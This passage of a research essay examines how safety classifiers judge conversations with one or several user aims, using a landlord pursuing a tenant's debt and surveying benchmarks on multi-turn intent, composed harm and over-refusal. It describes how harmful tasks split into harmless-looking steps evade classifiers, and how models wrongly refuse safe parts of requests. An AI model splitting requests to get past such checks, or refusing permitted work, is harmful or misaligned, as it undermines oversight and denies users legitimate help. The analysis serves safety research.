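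The study can't find multiple aims within a single prompt, because another model assigns each prompt one primary intent, such as debugging or writing new code, and is instructed to prioritize the main action if there are several. This is a reasonable way to find out what people mostly use coding agents for, but someone looking at the data might mistake one intent per prompt for a finding.

Kim and colleagues provide another estimate of reversals. Only 6 of their 491 intents came with a condition under which the user would drop them. Those six came from at most 6 of the 89 sessions, or 7%. The sessions contain 569 user replies after the opening requests, so users dropped an intent about once in 95 replies. That gives a switching probability *γ* of about 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the earlier calculation.

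That estimate of *γ* is probably too low. Kim and colleagues record a dropped intent only when new information led the user to replace it. If a user simply changes their mind, the researchers may treat the change as a refinement and keep only the final version. The switching rule also counts moving on after finishing a task as a switch, which is surely more common than abandoning one. Some of the 89 sessions come from the collection that Baumann and colleagues describe, so the two low figures are not independent evidence.

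### What users say they want at the start

In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) studied computer science students who spent four months building a web application with the help of a chatbot. Before each conversation, a student chose an intention from a list (such as generating code, debugging or asking about a programming language) or wrote their own. They couldn't change it later, and were supposed to start a new conversation if their intention changed.

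Two of the researchers then read 135 conversations and labelled each prompt with the intention that fitted it best. The control group used a chatbot that offered no extra guidance. In 16 of that group's 45 conversations (35.56%), more than half the prompts did not match the student's stated intention. With so few conversations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 50%.

Some of the mismatch was there from the beginning, so it doesn't by itself show that about a third of conversations change direction. In 12 of the 45 conversations, the first prompt didn't fit the stated intention. Another 16, not necessarily the same 16 as before, started in line with it and departed from it later. Across all three groups in the study, the first prompt didn't fit in 37% of the conversations that students had labeled as code generation and 11% of those labeled as debugging. Some students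 may have chosen code generation out of habit. Wittig and colleagues suggest that beginners have trouble deciding in advance what they want from the chatbot.

The intentions on the list are also kinds of activity, which don't match aims one to one. A student who asks for a login page and then asks what one line of it does has gone from generating code to asking about a language, but still wants a working login page. Another student might ask for two unrelated features and stay within "code generation" throughout. The study therefore gives better evidence against relying on a goal that users state at the start than it does about how many goals they have.

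### One, two or five aims for the landlord

The landlord's conversation has a different number of aims depending on what counts as one.

| What counts as one aim | Aims | How the requests divide |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose that the other requests serve, if the reference was meant to get the tenant to pay | 1 | Recover the debt |
| The same, if the reference was a favor | 2 | Give a reference; recover the debt |
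| A run of messages about the same task | 3 | The ledger; the reference; the demand, the employer's name and the letter to her |
| Each outcome he asks for | 5 | One for each request |

The first two rows apply the same rule, and they differ only in a fact about the landlord that the transcript doesn't contain. No amount of care in labeling would settle which is right, so a count of purposes will always be partly a guess. The count in the last row is much easier to reproduce, but it is a count of requests. (All four rows also leave out any wish to make trouble for the tenant, which he never expressed.)

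Kim and colleagues would count five intents, because they count a request and its replacement separately. Goal segmentation would probably give three goals, although one annotator might attach the ledger to the reference and another might treat finding the employer as a new goal. The two methods also treat follow-ups differently. If a user asks why a test fails and then says "Fix it", Kim and colleagues count two intents, since their rules separate a question from the request that follows its answer. An annotator dividing the conversation into goals would more likely count one.

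The median of five intents in coding sessions can't be compared directly with the median of one or two in shared conversations, because the coding study used a finer counting rule and left out sessions without any objections. Coding users may also have more aims. Separating these effects would require applying one counting rule to random samples of both kinds of conversation.

Comparisons within a study are safer, because the same model listed the intentions for all five chatbots that Yan and colleagues studied, and the same researchers judged all three groups of students. The average lengths of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and the shared conversations can also be compared, because counting turns requires no judgment about what anyone wants. These lengths support the fairly firm conclusion that a large share of chatbot conversations are too short for the choice between one goal and several to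 matter much. For longer conversations, where it could matter, the number of aims still depends mostly on the counting rule.

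## What a safety judgment misses when it is given one aim

A safety classifier has to reach a verdict however one counts the landlord's aims. Suppose it receives only the sentence "The user wants to recover $900 from a former tenant" instead of his conversation. A verdict based on a single aim can go wrong in at least four ways.

### Four errors

A one-sentence statement of a request's aim can be true and still leave out a harmful aim. Suppose the landlord wants his money but also wants to embarrass the tenant at work. The sentence about the $900 is true and probably describes his main purpose, so a careful annotator limited to one sentence would write it. The classifier then misses the harm and allows the letter to her employer. Ferrao and colleagues found that when the AIMS classifier missed harm, its sentences often had this fault.

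One alarming request can also make a harmless conversation look dangerous. Suppose the landlord has won in court and needs the name of his former tenant's employer to collect from her wages. Asking where she works is his most alarming request, so a summary written to err on the side of caution might lead with it: "The user wants to track down a former tenant." The classifier then flags the conversation, even though every request in it was acceptable.

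The third error is to miss harm that arises only when parts are combined. Requests 1, 3 and 4 give the landlord a rent ledger, a demand for payment and the name of the tenant's employer. Any landlord might reasonably have one of these. With all three, he has nearly everything he needs to expose the tenant's debt at work. A classifier that judges each request only by its own wording would allow them all.

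Finally, a classifier can refuse everything when only one part should be declined. If the operator's policy forbids disclosing a debt to an employer, request 5 violates it. But a classifier given the sentence "The user wants to shame a former tenant into paying" might block the whole conversation. That verdict is defensible for the conversation as a whole, but the classifier should have allowed the ledger and the demand.

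A longer list of goals would help mainly with the first of these errors. In the case of the landlord who won in court, the classifier needs a fact about him rather than another of his goals. The judge has to consider how the three harmless requests fit together, and avoiding the last error requires a verdict on each request.

### Turning several aims into one verdict

A classifier that has a list of aims or requests still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose it gives the ledger a 0.02 probability of harm, the demand 0.10 and the search for the employer 0.15, and that it flags a conversation when the combined probability exceeds 0.5. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

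| Rule | Calculation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.15) / 3 | 0.09 |
| Worst part | The largest of the three | 0.15 |
| Independent parts | 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Joint reading | A judge considers how the three fit together | 0.60 |

Only the joint reading crosses the threshold. One might suspect that the assumption of independence is to blame, but dropping it doesn't help much. If a conversation is harmful only when at least one of its parts is, then its probability of harm *P* must satisfy

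max *p*ᵢ ≤ *P* ≤ Σ *p*ᵢ,

however the parts are related. Here that means between 0.15 and 0.27. A judge who says 0.60 must therefore think there is at least a 0.33 chance that the combination is harmful even though no part is. A rule that only asks whether some part is harmful can't take account of that.

Averaging can also miss a plainly harmful request when the rest of the conversation is innocent. If one request has a 0.80 probability of harm and nine others have 0.02, the average is only about 0.10. Treating the requests as independent causes the opposite problem in long conversations. If every request has a 0.02 probability of harm, the combined probability passes 0.5 at the 35th request, and the classifier flags the user for making many requests. The worst-part rule avoids both problems and seems a sensible default when the requests are unrelated.

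Reading the requests together also produces false alarms. The landlord who won in court makes the same three requests as one who wants to cause trouble. If the judge assigns a 0.60 probability of harmful intent to everyone who makes them, it flags both. Even if that figure is right, 40 of every 100 such landlords it flags meant no harm. The figure may also be too high, because it is easier to invent a sinister story that connects three requests than to think of all the ordinary ones.

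Reading the requests together can also help a classifier decide which ones to decline. When a combination is over the threshold, the classifier can look for the smallest set of requests whose removal brings the rest below it. Without the employer's name, the ledger and the demand are ordinary papers to send to a tenant, so declining request 4 would be enough. The number of combinations to check grows quickly (ten requests have 1,023), but a classifier could start by leaving out one request at a time.

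### Intents that depend on the whole dialogue

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify an intent that no single message reveals. Each dialogue has three user messages about a scene and comes in a harmless and a harmful version. In the escalation setup, only the last message differs. For example, a user looking at a picture of people near a cliff asks what one of them is doing and then how close each is to the edge. In the harmless version, the user then asks about safety equipment, and in the harmful one, about which part of the rock might fail. In the context-switch setup, the first message states either a harmful or a harmless aim, and the same two questions follow.

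The models then had to choose the user's intent from four descriptions: the intent of the harmless version, that of the harmful version, and two plausible but wrong ones. The table gives the average accuracy of 15 models. Guessing would score 25%.

| Setup | Harmless dialogues | Harmful dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 81% | 53% |
| Context switch | 79% | 74% |

Models were much worse at recognizing harmful intents that emerged only at the end. A model that chose the harmless version's intent in those cases made the first of the four errors, but some of the wrong choices may have been the other two descriptions. The models also differed in which kind of intent they identified more often. In the escalation setup, GPT 5.2 identified 92% of the harmless intents and 75% of the harmful ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 identified 77% of the harmless intents and 83% of the harmful ones.

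Recognizing the intent did not ensure a good answer. Liu and colleagues had another model score the answers from 1 to 5, for safety in the harmful dialogues and for helpfulness in the harmless ones. They also tried five defenses on a Qwen model with eight billion parameters. One defense, which steers the model through its prompt, raised the model's safety score in the context-switch setup from 2.87 to 4.05 and its helpfulness score from 3.65 to 3.84. But the share of harmful intents that the model identified fell from 76% to 54%. A model can evidently behave more safely while describing the user's intent less accurately, so improving intent statements may not improve verdicts.

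Like most definitions of goal recognition, the benchmark assumes exactly one correct answer, so the results show how well models choose between aims but not whether they detect that a user has two.

### Harmless aims and dangerous facts

Even a complete list of the user's goals would miss some risks. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) built 195 conversations in which the user's goal is harmless throughout and the danger comes from something that happened earlier. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks for help making a cold tomato dish on the same board, which now looks empty. "The user wants to make a tomato dish" states the goal accurately and completely, but it omits the fact that the board was used for raw chicken.

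Each conversation has three or four user messages, and most include two or three images. Deng and colleagues counted a conversation as safe only if the model dealt with the risk once there was enough evidence for it and never gave unsafe advice. Claude Opus 5.5 met this standard in 92.7% of conversations and GPT-6 Sol in 92.5%. The average for 16 models was 57%, and the weakest, a small Qwen model, scored 2.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, so its narrow lead calls for some caution. Its safety verdicts matched human ones on 89.7% of a sample of 300.

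In the most useful part of the study, the researchers took 60 of the conversations and changed a single fact in one earlier user message so that the risk either remained or disappeared. They kept the final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies the same. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 meters and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 meters high. The table shows how often four models told the user to go ahead.

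| Model | Risk present | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12% | 84% |

All four models clearly used the earlier message. Their results also show a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 approved the fewest risky requests, but it failed to approve 27% of the safe ones. Some of those replies may have been reasonable clarifying questions, which counted as not going ahead.

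We could edit the landlord's conversation in the same way. In one version he says that he has won in court, and in the other he says that he hasn't been to court. His goal in both is to recover $900, so the goal statement is the same, even though request 4 may need different verdicts. To avoid this error, a designer has to record the facts that make a request acceptable or dangerous, as AgentTracer does with permissions.

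Showing a model all the information at once doesn't solve the problem. When Deng and colleagues combined each conversation's user messages and images into one request, the average safety rate fell from 57.4% to 56.2%. Seven models improved and nine got worse. Combining the messages also removed the models' chances to intervene partway through, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing everything together.

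### Risk that builds up over a conversation

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAST, a system designed to predict harm in a conversation. After each message and reply, RECAST estimates the probability that the conversation will first become unsafe one, two or three turns later, or will stay safe for all three. It issues a warning when the probability of harm within three turns passes a threshold, but it produces no statement of what the user wants.

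To predict whether a conversation will become unsafe, RECAST uses recent messages, older messages that have become relevant again, and a term for how the two interact. It gave early warning of 88.3% of the conversations that became unsafe, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of the harmless ones. Without the interaction term, it gave early warning of only 83.5%, and false alarms rose to 19.5%. This is fairly direct evidence that considering how the parts of a conversation fit together can reduce both missed warnings and false alarms.

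But longer conversations also gave RECAST more chances to raise a false alarm. In conversations of up to three turns, it anticipated 79.4% of the failures, with a false alarm rate of 5.3%. In conversations of eight turns or more, it anticipated 93.2%, but the false alarm rate was 19.3%. The false alarm rate also varied by subject and was highest for privacy, at 24.6%. A landlord's question about where someone works would probably fall into that category.

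These rates come from a dataset in which half the conversations are harmful. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful in ordinary use and the rates stayed the same, only about one warning in 140 would be correct. The true figure might be better, because Lin and colleagues deliberately made some of the harmless conversations difficult by rewriting the risky turns of harmful ones. Still, a warning like this seems to be a better reason to look closely than to refuse.

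Existing classifiers often miss the harm that the parts of a request add up to, even when given all the parts. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer, using harmful tasks divided into steps that look harmless. None of the four classifiers tested flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. The best of them, Llama Guard 3, flagged 22% after three steps and 27% with all the steps. The classifiers were given only the instructions, not the agent's actions. The comparison includes no harmless tasks, so it gives no false alarm rate.

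Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, distinguish two of the errors more precisely in requests to video generators. These requests can combine text, images, audio and video. The harm in a request is "composed" if none of the inputs is harmful on its own, and "diluted" if some but not all of them are. Of the benchmark's 11,024 harmful requests, the harm is composed in 1,450 and diluted in 7,224.

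Two classifiers that could examine every type of input caught 63% and 74% of the requests with two inputs, but 53% and 61% of those with four. The requests with four inputs include somewhat fewer direct ones, which are easier to catch, but this difference explains only about two points of the first classifier's ten-point drop. The researchers' own classifier, which learned to relate its verdict on each input to its verdict on the whole request, caught 84% of the requests with two inputs and 96% of those with four, so the decline isn't inevitable.

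### Recording more than one possible harm

A fuller record could list several harms as well as several goals. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lists several harms for requests to assistants in wearable devices such as smart glasses, which see what the user sees. The reference answer for each of its 2,902 harmful requests gives the action the user intends, a primary harm (who would suffer it, how, and with what consequence), and other harms plausible in the same situation. For the landlord's letter, the primary harm might be embarrassment at work, and an alternative might be that the tenant loses her job.

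A model under test must name the action and one harm, and it gets credit if that harm matches either the annotator's primary harm or an alternative. This is fairer than accepting only the primary harm, but it doesn't test whether the model can find all the harms.

Correctly stating the intended action did not reliably mean that a model had identified the harm. One small Qwen model identified the intended action correctly for 75% of the requests but the harm for only 37%. An AIMS sentence is also close to a statement of the action, so it could have the same weakness.

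Han and colleagues also scored understanding separately from refusal, and counted a request as understood only if the model correctly identified both the action and a harm. Refusals included answers that withheld the harmful help and offered something safer. Across nine models, the models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't. Gemini 3 Flash understood 71% of the requests but gave unsafe answers to half of those. Understanding seems to help, but a system that records every aim and harm correctly could still reach the wrong verdict. All the requests in the study are harmful, so it can't show whether listing more harms would also make models refuse more harmless requests.

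### Requests that are only partly acceptable

Few evaluations directly test the fourth error, refusing everything when only one part should be declined. Studies of refusal tend to use prompts that are harmful as a whole. For example, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines the refusals of 16 models with 200 prompts, and keeps only prompts that it classifies as unsafe. A test for the landlord's conversation would need to include both the acceptable ledger and the unacceptable letter, and check how the model responded to each.

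Some of the scoring methods for such a test already exist. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a 1-to-5 refusal scale. At level 2, a model leaves out some details or declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative. At level 5, it refuses "even safe adjacent requests", which is the fourth error. But the scale only measures how much the model refuses, not whether it declined the right part. A model that wrote the letter to the employer and declined the ledger could get the same score as one that did the opposite.

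*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) scores the harmful side of a mixed answer more carefully. An answer can begin with a refusal and still include material that helps with the harmful aim, so the benchmark doesn't treat a refusal as proof of safety. It gives one score for how far an answer makes the harmful aim seem legitimate and another for how far it enables that aim. A designer could add a check on whether the model completed the harmless part.

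Telling the model to decline only what is unsafe may not solve the problem. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tests this instruction among others. As its title indicates, system prompts in general change how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The instruction might therefore reduce refusals of both the ledger and the letter.

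Another approach is to allow more kinds of verdict. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to choose among allowing a request, warning the user, asking for a review and refusing. The classifier distinguishes an established hazard from a condition that someone still needs to verify. The landlord's request 4 could go to review until he shows that he has won in court, which would also help with the second error. On the researchers' own benchmark, the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the labels, was more than 28 percentage points higher than that of the model it was built from. But a single verdict of "review" for the whole conversation would delay the ledger along with the search.

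*LPG* (2026) describes a classifier that forms one hypothesis about the user's intent before checking the operator's rules, then lists every rule that the content breaks. The paper reports that this was more robust than considering intent and rules together. This result gives some support to starting with one statement, and the list of broken rules is more informative than a bare "unsafe" label. In the landlord's case, the list would show that the conversation broke the rule about disclosing debts, but the assistant would still have to work out which request broke it.

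### Testing one aim against several

The most direct evidence would come from having the same judge assess the same conversations twice, first with one statement of intent and then with a set of goals. No published study appears to have done this. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) comes closest. Its classifier, ARBITER, writes the strongest case that a prompt is harmless and the strongest case that it is harmful, then compares them and chooses one. The paper tests ARBITER against a version of the same model that wrote a single line of reasoning.

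The researchers trained each version on one of three datasets at a time and tested it on all three, which gives nine comparisons. With their own training method, which gives more weight to the final label, the version with two readings had the higher F1 in seven of the nine. Its average advantage was 1.0 point overall and 1.7 points on datasets it wasn't trained on. With ordinary training, it had the higher F1 in five, and the differences ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 25. The second reading seems to help a little, but only if the model also learns how to use it.

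However, the two readings are alternatives, and ARBITER has to choose one. The study therefore provides evidence about uncertainty over which single aim a request has, but it doesn't cover what happens when a judge learns that there are two.

The missing experiment would need conversations that several reviewers had already judged under a stated policy, both as a whole and request by request. Some should contain each of the four errors, in matched pairs such as the landlord with a court judgment and the landlord without one. People who didn't know the verdicts would then write the accounts, so that a model's mistakes in inferring goals wouldn't affect the comparison. The judge should see only one account at a time:

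- one sentence with the main goal;
- one sentence as long as the list;
- a list of goals;
- the same list with a note of how the goals relate;
- the whole conversation.

The longer sentence controls for length, since a list might help only because it has more words. The version with relations would show whether a plain list is enough when requests are harmful only in combination. In a second round, the judge could see each account alongside the conversation, which is closer to how the AIMS classifiers worked.

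The test should also include conversations with only one aim. A list adds no information there, so if the judge flagged more of these conversations when given a list, the format itself would be causing the extra flags. The researchers should report misses and false alarms separately, and count how many acceptable requests the judge refused along with an unacceptable one.

Such a study would need only about 340 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the list corrected 8% of the verdicts and spoiled 3%. Finding out which of the four errors the list prevents would take roughly that many conversations per error.

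## Whether several aims can be inferred reliably

In ordinary use, unlike in that experiment, a model has to write the description of the user's goals. A list that includes a wrong goal may help a classifier less than one accurate sentence would. Researchers who build assistants for tasks like booking hotels and playing music have measured this kind of mistake for years.

### Labels and dialogue states

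The simplest record of what a user wants is one label per utterance. A designer lists the possible intents in advance, such as BookRestaurant or GetWeather, and the system picks one. It is scored on the share of utterances it labels correctly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) still uses this format. It compares 41 models, each prompted to choose exactly one label from lists of 7 to 117. If the landlord had asked for the ledger and the reference in one message, a model following that instruction would have to leave one out, even if it understood both requests.

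Other systems can give an utterance several labels. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding*, describe four ways to choose them:

- The system estimates a probability for each label and keeps those above a threshold, such as 0.5.
- Each word votes, and the system keeps the labels that get votes from more than half of the words.
- The system predicts how many intents there are, then takes that many of the highest-scoring labels.
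- A language model writes out the labels directly.

None of these methods is clearly the best. Voting can miss a request that takes up only a few words of a long message, which would be a serious flaw in a safety classifier. A system that predicts the wrong number of intents will get the list wrong, and a language model may write labels that aren't among the options.

The third kind of record is a dialogue state, a set of slots and values that carries over from one message to the next. A slot is a detail the system needs, such as the day of a hotel booking, and its value is what the user has chosen. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) describes dialogue state tracking as extracting these details and keeping them accurate throughout the conversation. If the user changes Friday to Saturday, the system should replace that value and keep the rest. A state for the landlord's demand might contain "recipient: former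 tenant" and "amount: $900". It could not record a wish to embarrass her unless a designer had added a slot for it.

### Why longer records are more often wrong

Two common scores for a dialogue state can give very different impressions. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) defines joint goal accuracy as the share of turns at which the whole state is exactly right, and slot accuracy as the share of individual slots that are right.

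If a system gets each item right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* items right is

*p*ⁿ.

If a system infers each aim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five of five aims right about 77% of the time, and all ten of ten about 60% of the time. To get all five right 95% of the time, it would need to be right about 99% of the time on each. Errors often aren't independent, because one confusing message can cause several of them. Without assuming independence, a system with 95% accuracy on each of five aims could get them all right anywhere from 75% to 95% of the time.

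Slot accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it counts every slot the system tracks, including those the user never mentioned. Suppose there are 30 slots and the user has filled five. A system that records nothing still gets 25 slots right and scores 83%.

Neither score is quite what an overseer needs. Joint goal accuracy penalizes a system as much for omitting a birthday poem as for missing a threat. An overseer could tolerate many imperfect lists if the errors didn't change the verdict, so a list with a low joint score might still pass the test of sufficiency.

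### From joined sentences to whole conversations

In 2020, Qin and others introduced MixATIS and MixSNIPS, which became the standard tests for assigning several labels to one utterance. They joined requests from two older collections, ATIS (air travel) and SNIPS (a voice assistant), with words like "and". About 30% of the resulting utterances have one intent, 50% two and 20% three. Wu and colleagues compare the leading results on the original and the joined requests.

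| Measure | ATIS | MixATIS | SNIPS | MixSNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intents right | 98.5% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Slots (F1) | 96.8 | 91.7 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| All intents and slots right | 89.3% | 66.7% | 93.5% | 84.6% |

Joining the requests lowered accuracy on the intents by only about two points, but lowered accuracy on getting everything right by 9 to 23 points. More requests mean more details, so this is roughly what the formula predicts. The high intent scores are encouraging for anyone who wants a list of requests, but the systems chose from only 18 possible intents in MixATIS and 7 in MixSNIPS, and had trained on thousands of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a much older general model, found all the intents in only 22% of MixATIS utterances and 68% of MixSNIPS ones.

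The joined requests are also rather odd. Li and Zhu (2026), in *A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling*, give the example of a user who adds a singer to a playlist and asks whether it will be stormy in Aurora. They built two new collections by joining only requests that a language model judged likely to follow one another. Their system interpreted 71.5% of the new air travel requests entirely correctly, compared with 53.4% of those in MixATIS. Related requests may be easier to interpret together, though the new collection also had more training examples. Accuracy still fell as the number of intents rose. People do combine requests. Li and Zhu cite a 2019 finding that 52% of the utterances in an internal Amazon dataset had more than one intent.

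MultiWOZ is a benchmark for tracking dialogue states in more than 10,000 conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar subjects. *Beyond More Context* (Lin, 2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o reached a joint goal accuracy of 83.2% on version 2.4, compared with 55.1% for TRADE, a system from 2019. On the original version, the scores were 64.3% and 48.6%. Later versions corrected errors in the human annotation, so wrong labels probably account for a good part of ChatGPT-4o's apparent error rate on the original.

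Smaller models can benefit a lot from a better procedure. *GEM* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's joint goal accuracy improved by 26.74% when it alternated between reasoning and acting. Speech is much harder than text. In *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.5% and 20.8% on two sets of spoken conversations, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for the task scored 43.0% and 23.5%. An overseer of a voice assistant would probably have a far less reliable record than one that reads typed messages.

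A model can also fail to act on information it has. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, examined the internal activity of eight open models. Just before a model acted, they could read fairly well which kinds of detail were involved, such as a hotel's price range, but the exact values were much easier to read at the point where the user had mentioned them. After a user changed a value, the old one kept influencing the model's choices, though less strongly than before the change.

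They then looked at 687 details that one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had left out of its database queries:

- In 230 cases, the internal activity gave no sign that the detail was in play.
- In 38 cases, the model favored a wrong value.
- In 197 cases, neither problem appeared, and the model had apparently failed to use what it had.
- The other 222 cases were unclear.

A wrong action is therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstood the user. Dokme and Heck used the same readings to correct queries before five models sent them. This raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1% and task success from 27.2% to 37.1%, with negligible overhead.

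### Compound questions

An assistant that doesn't notice part of a request can't record the aim behind it. *Compound-QA* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models deal with every part of a message that asks several things. It used 1,500 compound questions of five types. Some types combine largely separate questions of fact, while others combine questions that depend on each other, such as why online learning spread so fast and then what effects it has had.

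Another model compared each answer with a reference answer written with GPT-4o and checked by people. It assessed whether the answer covered every part and was correct, and how varied its approach was. Llama 3.1 8B equaled or beat the reference in 23% to 27% of comparisons, depending on the subject area, and Qwen2.5 7B in 49% to 54%. Hou and colleagues report that the nine models they tested did notably worse on compound questions than on single ones, and that training on compound questions helped substantially.

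These percentages don't measure how often a model overlooked a question, because an answer could also lose to the reference on correctness or variety. The parts of each question share a topic, so the test doesn't cover requests for unrelated things, such as a spreadsheet formula and a poem.

The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of the ones in these studies and would probably make fewer errors per item. But better scores on these tests would not show whether models can reliably infer the purposes behind requests, because the tests cover only the requests and their details. A test of purposes would need correct answers that a transcript often doesn't contain, and even the AIMS annotators agreed only moderately about harm.

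### Asking the user

When the purpose of a request isn't clear from a transcript, an assistant can ask, or the user can volunteer it. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CarryOnBench, a benchmark that tests how models respond to such clarifications. It starts from 398 queries that look harmful but have a harmless intent. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and later explains that it is for a marketing course. The harmless intents come from an earlier dataset in which 21 people judged each query in its context.

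The simulated user follows a script of moves. Some clarify the intent by explaining the purpose, asking again with the purpose included, or turning to a related question that serves it. Others only object to a refusal, reword the original query, or add filler like "I see, okay". For each query, the researchers made 15 conversations of 4 to 12 messages, ten with at least one clarification and five without, for 5,970 in total. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the user's lines, and most reviewers found 82% of a sample natural.

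To measure helpfulness, Zheng and colleagues wrote a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information that each user needed, and counted the share that the model supplied at any point. They removed items that could enable misuse. GPT-5.2 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and each conversation received the score of its most harmful answer. The table shows 6 of the 14 models. The last two columns give the share of conversations with a harmful answer, meaning one rated 4 or higher.

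| Model | Needs met by first answer | Needs met if intent stated at once | Needs met after clarification | Harmful at first answer | Harmful after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 72% | 75% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 9% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 18% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
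| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 25% | 53% | 6% | 29% |

All 14 models became much more helpful when the user clarified. Their first answers met 10.5% to 37.6% of the user's needs, while conversations with clarification met 37.0% to 75.2%. Conversations of the same lengths without clarification gained only 5 to 20 points, so most of the improvement came from the new information rather than from continuing the conversation.

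Thirteen of the models also met more needs after clarification than when the user stated the intent at the start. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that context built up over a conversation works better than stating the intent at the start. That conclusion seems premature, because the user who stated the intent at the start got only one answer, while the others got two to six. A fair comparison would let that user ask follow-up questions too.

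Every model also gave harmful answers in more conversations after clarification. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of this is again due to length, because each conversation is judged by its worst answer and longer conversations have more answers. On the five-point scale, harmfulness rose by an average of about 1.5 points with clarification and 0.65 without, so clarification accounts for a little over half of the rise. The user in these conversations means no harm, so a high rating means that the answer would help someone who did.

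When users explained their purpose, the helpfulness of the next answer rose 16 points above a model's average, and when they asked again with the purpose included, it rose 15 points. But asking again added 0.84 points of harm, compared with 0.32 for explaining. An assistant that needs to know why the landlord wants the employer's name might therefore do better to ask about his purpose than to invite him to rephrase.

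Objecting to a refusal lowered helpfulness by 7 points and didn't make the answer any safer. Fillers such as "I see, okay" lowered it by about 15. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat a user who pauses as more suspicious than one who objects. A simpler explanation is that fillers contain no request, so a short reply is appropriate.

Refusing at first gave little lasting protection. Conversations with clarification ended with similar average harm scores, between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the model's first answer was a flat refusal or mostly helpful.

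### False and incomplete clarifications

Users can lie about their intent. Zheng and colleagues address this objection by giving every simulated user a harmless intent that people have checked. The benchmark therefore rewards the right behavior toward honest users, but it can't measure what a dishonest user would get by sending the same messages. The rise in harmful answers indicates that some models would give such a user quite a lot of harmful content.

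One reply is to let a user's clarification affect only which safe help the assistant gives, as the checklist does. Someone who falsely claims to be taking a marketing course would then get an explanation of how brands develop a voice, which is little use for fraud. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to this, though it met only half of the users' needs.

Another reply is that even an unverified explanation is evidence, though it is weaker evidence if a liar could easily give it. Suppose 1,000 landlords ask for an employer's name, and 50 of them want to harass the tenant. The assistant asks why they need it. If all 950 others and 40 of the harassers say that they have won in court, harassers make up 4.0% of those who give this answer, down from 5%. With the benefits and harms in the earlier example of 100 landlords, naming the employer was the best response only if fewer than about 1% were harassers,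 so it is still not the best response after they answer.

Now suppose the assistant asks for the court's decision, and 800 of the honest landlords and 5 of the harassers produce a convincing document. The harassers' share falls to 0.6%, and naming the employer becomes the best response. The other 150 honest landlords would have to make do with advice about lawful routes. (All these numbers are invented.)

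An incomplete answer is harder to deal with than a false one. A landlord can have a genuine court decision, truthfully say that he wants to collect his money, and also want to embarrass the tenant. Checking the document would confirm his stated goal but reveal nothing about the other. Asking users works well for finding out which of two letters they want, but it is unlikely to reveal a goal they would rather not mention.

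### Showing users the inferred goals

An assistant could instead infer a list of goals and let the user correct it. Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *OnGoal*, built a chat interface that displays such a list. After each message, GPT-4o carries out three steps:

1. It infers goals from the message.
2. It merges them with the existing list, by combining similar goals, replacing an old goal with a new one, or keeping both.
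3. It evaluates whether the assistant's answer confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal, and quotes passages as evidence.

In OnGoal, the user sees colored marks under each message and can open an explanation that includes the phrase from which the system inferred the goal. A side panel shows the list of goals and its history. The user can lock a goal to keep it unchanged, mark it as complete, or restore one that the system merged. OnGoal defines a goal as a question, request, offer or suggestion, so its list is closer to a record of requests than of purposes.

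Coscia and colleagues had 20 people write an article with the help of a chatbot, ten with OnGoal and ten with a plainer interface. Each participant had two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands. For example, one boss wanted conversational language and rich imagery, and the other wanted formal language and facts.

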